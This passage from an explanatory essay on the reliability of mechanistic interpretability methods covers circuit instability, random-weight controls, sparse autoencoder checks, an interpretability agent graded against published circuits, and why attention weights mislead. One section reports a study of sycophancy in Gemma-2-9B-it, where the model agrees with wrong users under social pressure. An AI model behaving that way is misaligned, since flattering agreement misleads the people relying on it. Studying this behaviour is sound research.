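After choosing the prompts, the researcher chooses a measure and a pass threshold. The IOI circuit scores 87 per cent by one measure and 99 by another, so a researcher who picks the measure after seeing both scores can report whichever supports the conclusion they prefer. Fixing the threshold in advance removes some of this freedom, but the researcher can still adjust the settings of the search program.

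Search programs typically score every connection in the network on each prompt, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. In the 2026 version of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured how much the scores vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. With exact patching, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often close to half its mean. Patching every connection exactly is slow, so most programs estimate the effects from gradients, a method called edge attribution patching. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

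They then tested what this does to the finished circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and ran the whole search on each. To compare two circuits they used the Jaccard index:

> overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Across three models and three tasks, two circuits found from resampled data had an average overlap of only 0.56. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when the new datasets came from a wider family of prompts or used reworded prompts. Circuits in the two Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small.

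The search settings had an even larger effect. For the year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally faithful, each disagreeing with the model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts. But they contained between 10 and 28 connections, and their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. A researcher who hoped to see a particular connection could choose settings that produced a circuit with it and still report about the same faithfulness.

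The other two tasks are weaker evidence for this model. Every setting there produced a circuit that disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, and these poor circuits, unsurprisingly, also differed from each other. The Jaccard index also counts a marginal connection as heavily as an essential one, so some of these circuits may share a stable core and differ only in marginal connections, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

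This instability leads to confirmation bias when a researcher runs the search several times and the expected circuit appears in one of the runs. A researcher who runs it once, with settings chosen beforehand, will still make errors, but in random directions.

### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made very many comparisons without correcting for their number, and parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. If a method also finds an explanation in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, finding one in a trained network proves little.

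The paper turns this into a test. Apply the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, then calculate:

> p = (1 + random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + all random copies)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this small number can give a result below 0.05. The paper reports three experiments with 100 random copies each. All of them use probes (small classifiers):

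- **Whether a film review is positive.** Probes did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT. At no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.
- **Where a place is on the map.** The copies of Pythia-160m kept the trained vectors for each token and had random weights everywhere else. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

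A probe on a random network can detect real information. The words of a film review contain information about whether it is positive, and some of that information survives random processing. It is a mistake to conclude that the network learned to compute it. For the map of the world, the trained layers do add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. A researcher who expects a language model to contain such a map will probably take a good score as confirmation and see no reason to test a random network.

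Similar problems affect sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to divide a network's activations into parts that are easier to name than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

> x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with nearly every z equal to 0

Each d is a learned direction that researchers hope corresponds to one concept. Usually a language model writes a description of the texts that activate the direction. The description is then scored by how well a language model can use it to predict which tokens activate that direction.

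Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained model. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated, and the descriptions scored little better than chance.

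The trained model did differ from the random ones in its later layers, where directions responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, a direction usually responded to only one or a few tokens, at every depth. The score for descriptions doesn't reflect this difference, because a description like "responds to the word *the*" can be perfectly accurate.

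Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed its dictionary at random directions, in another they fixed the part that determines when each direction is active, and in a third they let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 in a test of targeted edits to the model. They reconstructed the activations somewhat less well (0.79 compared with 0.85). Each version still learned something, unlike a random network, but an autoencoder can evidently get most of its standard scores without a learned dictionary.

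They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type recovered 43 per cent. A researcher who saw only the 71 per cent might reasonably have thought the method worked.

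### Naming the heads

A label such as "name mover" suggests what to look for next, and readers tend to remember the label better than the evidence for it. The Anthropic researcher who described the arithmetic study gives the example of a neuron labeled a golden retriever detector that responds to floppy ears, and therefore to several breeds of dog. A more accurate name would fix that mistake, but a component can also do several unrelated things, and then no single name fits. Testing a neuron only on photographs of golden retrievers would not reveal either problem.

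Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that published labels can be doubtful too. They built an AI agent that works out what each component of a known circuit does, and graded it against six published analyses. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of components. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments and read the results, repeating this until it settled on a description. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and translate internal states into predicted words, and it used these tools an average of 14.2 times per component. Claude then grouped the components by role.

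A second model, GPT-5, acted as judge and matched each description with one of the roles from the published analysis. Because it chose from a short list, even random choices would sometimes have been right.

| Task | Model | Components | Published roles | Right by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names (IOI) | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 17% |
| Choosing between two names (IOI) | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 14% |
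| Comparing years | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 50% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 33% |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 33% |
| Objects in boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 25% |

The agent seemed to do fairly well, though it rarely matched the published analyses perfectly. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an interpretation in one go, with no chance to run experiments. Either the agent's experiments contributed little, or the grades didn't measure what they contributed. Haklay and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the grades depend only on the final description, so an agent gets no credit for checking whether its idea holds on new kinds of sentences.

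Haklay and colleagues also found that some published labels were questionable. In a 2024 analysis of Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues had called head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the highest attention weight in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may still be right for the sentences in the original study, since a head can behave differently on other text, and 42 per cent may still be a strong preference in a long text. But a reader who saw only a few clear examples would expect a far higher figure. In the task with objects in boxes, several heads that the original researchers had described as fetching the contents of the right box did not do so consistently either.

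This makes agreement with published work a poor test, because an agent that repeats a wrong label scores higher than one that corrects it. The agent may also already know the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed heads by number and gave their roles. It correctly named the three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads, and it listed the three duplicate-token heads that Wang and colleagues report, plus two others. The agent did not reveal this knowledge in its normal work, where it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly used its own terms for the roles. On the objects-in-boxes task, it showed no sign of having memorised the paper, but it could guess something close to the published algorithm from the task alone.

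To see how far the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

> result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Performance fell sharply when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. Below 0.7 it hardly fell, although at α = 0.7 the shuffled results have more than twice the weight of the real ones. The agent may still have been able to make out the real pattern, or it may have filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

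Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's output very little. They swapped every pair of heads in each circuit and checked whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Groups from the original paper | Agent, average run | Agent, best run |
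|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI in Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The last two columns show that the agent beats the human researchers on three of the five tasks in its best run, but on none in an average run. Haklay and colleagues report both figures, but someone who published only the best of many runs would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data.

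### Checking a circuit with the tool that found it

Suppose all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have no effect on some behaviour, and a researcher measures each with a little random noise. The highest of the 144 measurements will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, which looks like a clear effect. Repeating the measurement on the same prompts gives the same number, because the noise came from the choice of prompts. On new prompts, that head's measured effect will be zero on average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts the history of neuroscientists who had the same problem. In 2009, Vul and colleagues traced implausibly strong links between brain and behaviour to analyses that were not independent of each other.

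Testing on new prompts removes this error, but not a weakness in patching itself. Patching can produce an effect through a normally dormant route, as Makelov and colleagues showed, and it may do so again on new prompts. A researcher who uses patching both to find a circuit and to confirm it has shown only that patching gives consistent results.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers hide this gap by using causal words without saying when those words are justified. To conclude from a patch that a circuit causes a behaviour, we have to assume that the circuit includes every relevant route, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that these assumptions hold, but papers often present it as if it did.

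In a review of ten well-known papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues, none had a section listing its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight fully or partly treated a score as a substitute for stating the assumptions. The other two were both about how such methods fail. In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no section on assumptions, but an abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether the paper has one. Under a strict rule, 19 of the 30 papers used a score as a substitute, and under a lenient rule, 26 did.

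These figures deserve some caution. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves to support a position they already held, and one person coded them all, a design prone to confirmation bias. They acknowledge that the sample can't show how common the problem is. In the larger audit, the two coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The verdict on Wang and colleagues also seems harsh. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes, but Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test for that case and reported that the circuit failed its hardest version.

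Lin and Liu propose a remedy that takes little work. A paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. They concede that authors might turn this into boilerplate. Even then, a written assumption gives a sceptical reader something specific to challenge.

### Which safeguards help

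Testing on held-out prompts protects against claims that fit only the noise in one sample, but not against claims that hold only for one source of data if both samples come from that source. More questions from Quora would probably have supported the song-title reading of neuron 221, whereas sentences from Wikipedia refuted it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend using several datasets. For a circuit, this means testing the heads on ordinary text as well as on new sentences from the same templates. The result may be a narrower claim, for example that a head copies names in IOI sentences but mostly does something else in other text.

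Rival hypotheses help if they predict different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with explicit alternatives, such as random weights, shuffled labels or a partly trained version of the same model. Random weights show how much of an effect comes from the input and the architecture, while a partly trained model shows when in training the effect appeared. But listing alternatives isn't enough. Haklay and colleagues' agent had to name at least three hypotheses in every round, and its grades were no better than those of the system that ran no experiments of its own.

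Blind labelling is underused, though it takes little work. A researcher could mix a circuit's heads with heads from outside it, remove their numbers, and ask colleagues to assign roles from the attention patterns and patching results. If they find as many name movers outside the circuit as inside, the label means little. The random sentences in the BERT study served the same purpose and showed how often labellers see patterns by chance. Blinding only hides which heads belong to the circuit, so labellers who know the task may still guess what roles to expect. A language model used as a labeller may identify a published circuit from the prompts even without the head numbers, so unpublished circuits would be safer.

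Outside replication is the broadest check, provided the second team makes its own choices. Running the original code on the original prompts only checks the calculations. In neuroscience, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported in 2020 that different research groups obtained different results from the same dataset and the same question. A similar project for circuits could give several teams the same model and behaviour, and let each choose its prompts, measures and settings. The organisers could also measure confirmation bias directly by telling the teams different things about what earlier work had found. GPT-2 small is free to download and runs on an ordinary computer, so the project would mainly require researchers' time.

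## Why attention weights do not show what caused an output

Colleagues who label heads from their attention patterns assume that the patterns show what the heads do, even if they don't know which heads belong to the circuit. Some labels in the IOI circuit, such as "previous-token head", describe only where a head attends. Attention patterns are easy to plot and often easy to read, so researchers tend to look at them first. The weights are part of the model's computation, but are only one of two factors that determine what a head adds to the residual stream.

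### Weight times value

A head multiplies each attention weight by a transformed value and adds up the results:

> hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

An attention plot shows the weights Aᵢⱼ and leaves out the transformed values O V xⱼ.

In an invented example, a head attends from the end of an IOI sentence to "When" with a weight of 0.9 and to "Mary" with a weight of 0.1. For simplicity, the residual stream has only two dimensions. Each unit in the first dimension adds one point to the logit difference, and the second dimension doesn't affect it.

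| Attended word | Weight | Transformed value | Length of value | Weight × length | Effect on logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When" | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| "Mary" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

"Mary" receives a tenth of the attention but contributes 0.3 of the 0.39 points, or 77 per cent. Someone who saw only the weights would think the head's output depended mostly on "When".

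The fifth column is called value-weighted attention. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues used it in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) to study how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then sorted the heads that directly affect the answer into four rough groups. For example, "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer, while "single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.

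This correction still ignores direction. If the transformed value of "Mary" were (0, 5), its value-weighted attention would still be 0.5, but it wouldn't change the logit difference. A value of (−3, 4) would lower the difference, as the negative name movers do. The last column of the table accounts for direction, but covers only the direct route from the head to the output. In Chinchilla, head 18 in layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect, because it supplies information that directs the attention of the correct letter heads.

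An attention weight also refers to a position, and by the later layers a position holds information about more than its own word. The induction heads in the IOI circuit, for example, attend to "went" only because the previous-token heads have copied information there from the word before it. Someone who read these weights as weights on words would wrongly conclude that the verb matters for choosing the name.

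### Attention sinks

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is useful. In many language models, that weight goes to the first token, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues described this in 2024 and called it an attention sink. If the value vector at the first token is small, the head adds almost nothing to the model's computation despite the high attention weight.

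A large weight on a small value can therefore still affect the output, because it leaves less weight for other tokens. In the example above, "When" supplies almost nothing itself, but its weight of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for "Mary". If the head put all its weight on "Mary", it would add 3 points to the logit difference instead of 0.39.

Sinks are common. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, counted the heads that attend mainly to the first token, at least 30 times as strongly as to other positions. They made up 43 per cent of the heads in Pythia-160M, 54 per cent in Pythia-1B and 78 per cent in OLMo-1B. In OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only a few of its MLP blocks, they made up 68 per cent. Averaging attention over all heads would make the first token look the most important in almost any text.

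Xu's results show that discarding sink heads before looking for a circuit can help or hurt. One task used prompts such as "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in", where the model has to name the right city. In each model, Xu selected the five heads with the strongest attention to that city. In Pythia 1B, four of the five were sink heads, and ablating all five raised accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent. When Xu excluded sink heads and selected again, ablating the new five lowered accuracy by 16 points. In OLMo 1B, all five were sink heads, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 27 points, while ablating the five selected without sink heads made almost no difference. When tested individually, three of OLMo's five sink heads helped with the task, one interfered and one did nothing.

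### The dispute of 2019

Researchers were arguing about attention before most circuit research began. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the argument to early work that plotted attention weights and found what looked like grammar. In 2019, for example, Clark and colleagues reported that some heads in BERT linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake". Such patterns made it natural to treat the weights as explanations of what a model did.

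That same year, Jain and Wallace published "Attention is not Explanation". According to Kadem and Zheng, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights very different from the ones the model had learned could lead to identical predictions. Serrano and Smith compared attention with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. The two agreed only weakly, and removing words with high attention often made little difference.

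Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with "Attention is not not Explanation". Kadem and Zheng credit them with distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, and a faithful one correctly describes what the model used. If a film review classifier attends to "wonderful" when it labels a review positive, the attention weights provide a plausible explanation of the label. Testing whether that explanation is also faithful requires intervening on the model to see whether the label depends on that word.

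Jain and Wallace's result rules out the common inference that if a model attended to a word, its answer depended on attending to that word. The original weights may still be part of how the model reached its answer, even if a different set would have given the same one.

Most of the models in this dispute were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, with an attention layer near the output. The same arithmetic applies in transformers, so if two positions have the same transformed value, a head can shift weight from one to the other without changing its output. The link between attention and importance is also weak in transformers, although the exact correlations from 2019 do not apply to them.

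Attention weights are, if anything, even less reliable as explanations in transformers. In a recurrent network with one attention layer, everything the classifier receives has gone through those weights. In a transformer, information can bypass any given head through the residual stream and the other heads, and later layers may not use what the head adds. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues tested BERT's 144 heads across several tasks in 2019 and found that most contributed very little. A head that contributes very little still has an attention pattern that someone could plot and interpret.

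### Different patterns for the same task

The alternative weights in the 2019 tests were artificial, so ordinary training might still lead to the sensible pattern. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using a language made only of brackets. The brackets must match, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs to know the last unmatched opening bracket. A programmer would keep the open brackets in a stack, with the latest on top. The obvious pattern is therefore for an attention head to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

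A head can also solve the task while attending equally to everything. Take the beginning "[()". Only the square bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket has to be "]". Suppose the head gives each of the three brackets a weight of 1/3, and their transformed values are a for "[", b for "(" and −b for ")":

> (a + b − b) / 3 = a / 3

The matched pair cancels out, leaving only the open bracket. When several brackets are open, the model also has to identify the innermost one. The first layer can record how deeply each bracket is nested, so that brackets at different depths have different directions. The MLP layer after the head can then find the deepest open bracket.

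Wen and colleagues turned this into a general condition. They considered two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. For every matched pair, the contributions have to cancel:

> w(open) · v(open) + w(close) · v(close) = 0

Here w is the attention weight before the softmax divides by the total, and v is the value after a normalisation step subtracts its mean. Under mild assumptions, such a model can predict optimally at every length only if it meets this condition. The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a text. These don't change which bracket is still open, but if each pair left even a small remainder, enough of them would outweigh the signal from the open bracket. The condition applies to weights and values together, so many different attention patterns can satisfy it, including equal attention to every position.

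Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on texts with two kinds of brackets, nested at most four deep. Every model predicted at least 97 per cent of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. Models that differed only in their random starting point also had different patterns. The researchers measured this by summing the squared differences between two models' attention weights on the same 16 brackets, then averaging over models from 40 starting points.

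| Models compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard training, with information about position | 2.20 |
| Standard training, without information about position | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth (one version) | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

With standard training, the attention patterns of two successful models differed by more than three quarters as much as random patterns do. In the third row, one version of the restricted model learned nearly the same pattern every time, so the amount of variation depends on the model's design. Models with attention fixed to be equal everywhere also learned the task, with over 99 per cent accuracy.

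The models did much worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Models that came closer to meeting the balance condition tended to do better, and training that encouraged balance improved the results. The measure that predicted success combined the weights with the values, whereas an attention plot shows only the weights.

The bracket-matching experiments by Wen and colleagues show that a model can do a task well without the attention pattern a person would expect. The experiments used a two-layer model, which is much simpler than a language model, and Wen and colleagues don't claim that readable patterns never emerge or never matter. They also proved that two transformers with different functions can share any single weight matrix one chooses to inspect. The proof constructs these networks by deleting weights from a much larger random one, so it doesn't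 show how often training produces such pairs.

### The expected pattern in three models

Xu tested whether models need the heads that do have the expected attention pattern, using four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. For each task, Xu selected the five heads that best fitted the pattern, replaced their outputs with averages and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. As a control, Xu ablated random sets of five heads from the same layers.

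The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the change for random heads in brackets. The random figures are averages of ten draws in the first three rows and single figures in the last.

| Task | Expected attention | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names (IOI) | from the end to the right name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Comparing years | from the end to the last digits of the first year | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
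| Continuing a series | from the last item to itself | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |
| Finding a person's city | from the end to the right city | +37 (−7.6) | −27 (+6.0) | −9 (about −6) |

The heads in the first row have the attention pattern of the name movers in GPT-2 small, but ablating them clearly hurt accuracy only in OLMoE. The loss there was 18 points, well outside the usual range for random sets, which had a standard deviation of 5.1 points. In OLMo, the loss was within one standard deviation of the random average. In Pythia, accuracy rose by 7 points, about one standard deviation above the random average, which is too little to show that the heads reduce accuracy. There is also no sign that Pythia relies on these heads, although they attend to the right name. Pythia does rely on heads that attend to the previous token. Ablating those lowered its accuracy by 82 points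 but raised OLMoE's by 26.

In some cases, the expected attention pattern was a good guide to which heads mattered. In the year-comparison task in Pythia, ablating the five heads selected by this pattern severely hurt performance, while ablating random heads made no difference. The results for continuing a series are harder to interpret because, in OLMo, all five selected heads are in the first layer, where ablating almost any five heads does serious damage.

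Xu describes the name-mover-like heads in Pythia as correlates, which attend to the right name because earlier layers have already computed the answer. That conclusion may be premature. Ablating the heads with the S-inhibition pattern lowered Pythia's score by 33 points. Ablating both these and the name-mover-like heads lowered it by 53 points and changed the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit. The name-mover-like heads may well have a useful role that other heads can take over when they are ablated, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

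Accuracy can also hide an effect. When Xu ablated the S-inhibition-like heads in OLMoE, accuracy rose by a point, but the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still scored the right name higher, but by a much smaller margin. Ablating the heads for comparing years in OLMo barely affected accuracy but reduced the logit difference by 1.98.

This is a single-author preprint, and Xu tested only one trained copy of each of three models, all small by current standards. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name in only 57 per cent of prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent. Such a large gap suggests that the prompts or code differed, and it would be worth resolving before anyone relies on the exact numbers for the other models.

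### Large attention, small effect

Two other 2026 preprints report mismatches between attention and effect within a single model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They presented 948 situations involving social pressure to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, which played either a neutral character or one of three agreeable ones, who give in to keep harmony, win approval or avoid conflict.

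Head 12 in layer 26 changed its attention more than any other head when the model played an agreeable character, but ablating it barely changed the output. The researchers conclude that the shift in attention results from information already in the residual stream and doesn't cause the agreeable behaviour. However, their evidence comes from ablating heads in groups, and even their ten highest-priority heads together accounted for only 1.6 to 4.4 per cent of the effect of a full layer. When individual heads matter so little, it is not very surprising that removing this one had little effect. Other heads may also have compensated for its loss.

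They also report the opposite case, in which head 7 in layer 30 stood out in their ablations but not in any of six measures, most of which describe its attention. They call it the head most specific to sycophancy because setting its output to zero did 13 to 23 times as much damage as replacing it with an average. But a high ratio means that the average is a good substitute for the head's output, which seems to count against a specific role. The result is stronger evidence that attention measures can miss a head whose removal matters than it is that this head is involved in sycophancy.

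In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) found a mismatch between positions in the input. The model, a two-layer transformer with about 500,000 parameters, sorts elliptic curves (a kind of equation studied in number theory) into two classes with about 99 per cent accuracy. Its input for each curve is a list of 128 numbers, and the numbers at prime positions (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) determine all the others. Konda patched one position at a time from a curve of one class into a curve of the other and measured what share of the difference in output this restored.

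| Position | Effect of patching | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect even though it received almost no attention, while position 11, which received the most, had very little effect. But the attention weights come from only one of the model's eight heads, so another head may carry the information from position 31. All the effects are small because each patch leaves the other 127 numbers unchanged, and differences of one or two hundredths may not be very stable. Like Xu's paper, this one has a single author.

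Attention weights correctly suggested that the model relies on primes, but they were misleading about which primes matter most. Konda trained 50 copies of the model, and 198 of the 200 heads in their first layers attended more to prime positions than to the others. This fits the mathematics, because the prime positions contain all the information.

### From pattern to hypothesis

An attention pattern can itself be a cause, and researchers can test this by changing the pattern. The formula for a head's output suggests two separate interventions:

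> effect of new weights = Σⱼ (A′ᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) · O V xⱼ
>
> effect of new values = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)

One intervention changes where the head attends but leaves the information at each position unchanged. Another keeps the attention pattern but replaces the information at each position with that from another prompt. If the head copies a name from a certain position, the output should change both when its attention moves elsewhere and when a different name appears at that position.

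Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the first intervention on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They found when in training a model learned a task, such as repeating a sequence it had seen before. They then took the last version saved before that point and forced some of its heads to use the attention patterns of the first version that could do the task. They left everything else in the earlier model the same. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the attention patterns were a large part of what these earlier models lacked.

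Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads whose patterns helped most on the same prompt, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts. Patterns from randomly chosen heads would be a useful comparison. Still, this is the right kind of evidence for a claim about attention, because the researchers changed the weights and measured the effect on the answer. A plot of the same patterns would have shown only that they appeared at about the same time as the ability.

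Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention patterns are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening, as Erramilli did with the heads of Qwen2.5-7B. Patterns can also help rule out a hypothesis. If a head gives a position almost no weight and the value vector there is not unusually large, the head can't be taking much directly from that position.

Lieberum and colleagues used attention both to reject a hypothesis and to form one. The "correct letter" heads, which wrote Chinchilla's answer to multiple-choice questions, might have attended to the text of the right option and taken the letter from there. The researchers rejected this idea because the heads attended to the letters themselves. They then proposed that the heads identify the nth item in a list, and tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters. On these relabelled questions,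 a simplified version of the heads, derived from questions with the usual labels, recovered only a third to half of the loss. The heads seem to use the order of the options to some extent, but also something specific to the letters A to D, which the attention patterns on ordinary questions could not have revealed.

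## Crediting attention heads with work done elsewhere in the network

Intervening on a head, unlike inspecting its attention pattern, shows whether a behaviour depends on it. But a head with a proven effect may only move information that another part of the network computed or will use. Suppose an MLP layer compares two numbers and a head brings it one of them. Ablating the head ruins the comparison, even though the head doesn't do the comparing. When Xu ablated five heads that attend to the first year, Pythia 1B's accuracy at comparing years fell by 69 points. One would expect that loss whether the heads compare the years or only fetch one.

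### Why attention attracts the credit

Attention patterns are easy to plot, but there is no comparable picture of an MLP layer. The early theory also came mostly from models without MLP layers, and researchers first found induction heads in a two-layer model of this kind. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the idea to large models, where MLP layers make the weights much harder to analyse. It therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences: after "A B … A", the head attends to B and makes B more likely. Researchers can find heads that fit this definition without learning anything about what the MLP layers contribute.

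The choice of task matters too. In the IOI task, the answer is already in the prompt, so a head can produce it by copying. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) point out in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that copying can't explain how a model predicts a word that has not yet appeared. They looked for MLP neurons in GPT-2 Large that raise the score of one particular token, and for the heads that activate those neurons. For example, one head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as". In their account, the head recognises the phrase and activates the neuron that supplies the word.

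The evidence for such pairs is fairly weak. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head was active, then used it to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The average score was 0.575, and guessing would score about 0.5.

### Comparing years in GPT-2 small

The year-comparison circuit is a clearer case of divided work. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32, and no such number appears in the prompt. They measured performance as the probability of all valid years minus that of all invalid ones:

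> probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > 32 − Σ p(y) over y ≤ 32

GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 on a scale from −1 to 1 over 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years. Hanna and colleagues created the corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. With these prompts, a component that normally favours years above 32 favours all years above 01, many of which are wrong.

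Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done for IOI, but tested the MLP layers as well as the heads. MLP layers 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects, along with one head. An MLP layer at the end of the sentence can't read the start year from an earlier position, so they looked for the components that bring it there and found a small group of heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend from the last position to the start year.

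To see what each component contributes, they multiplied its output by the model's final matrix, which shows which tokens it raises (a method called the logit lens). After "1732", the heads mostly raise "32", which is itself a wrong answer. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the years above 32, and layer 11 raises roughly the next 50 years. Layer 8 shows no such cut-off. It works mainly through the later MLP layers, as one can see from how far performance falls when one patches each route separately:

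| MLP layer | Direct route to the output | Route through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

The ten most important neurons in layer 10 add up to a rough version of greater-than, but no single neuron performs the comparison. A neuron always raises and lowers the same tokens, and its activation only determines by how much, whereas the correct cut-off changes with the start year.

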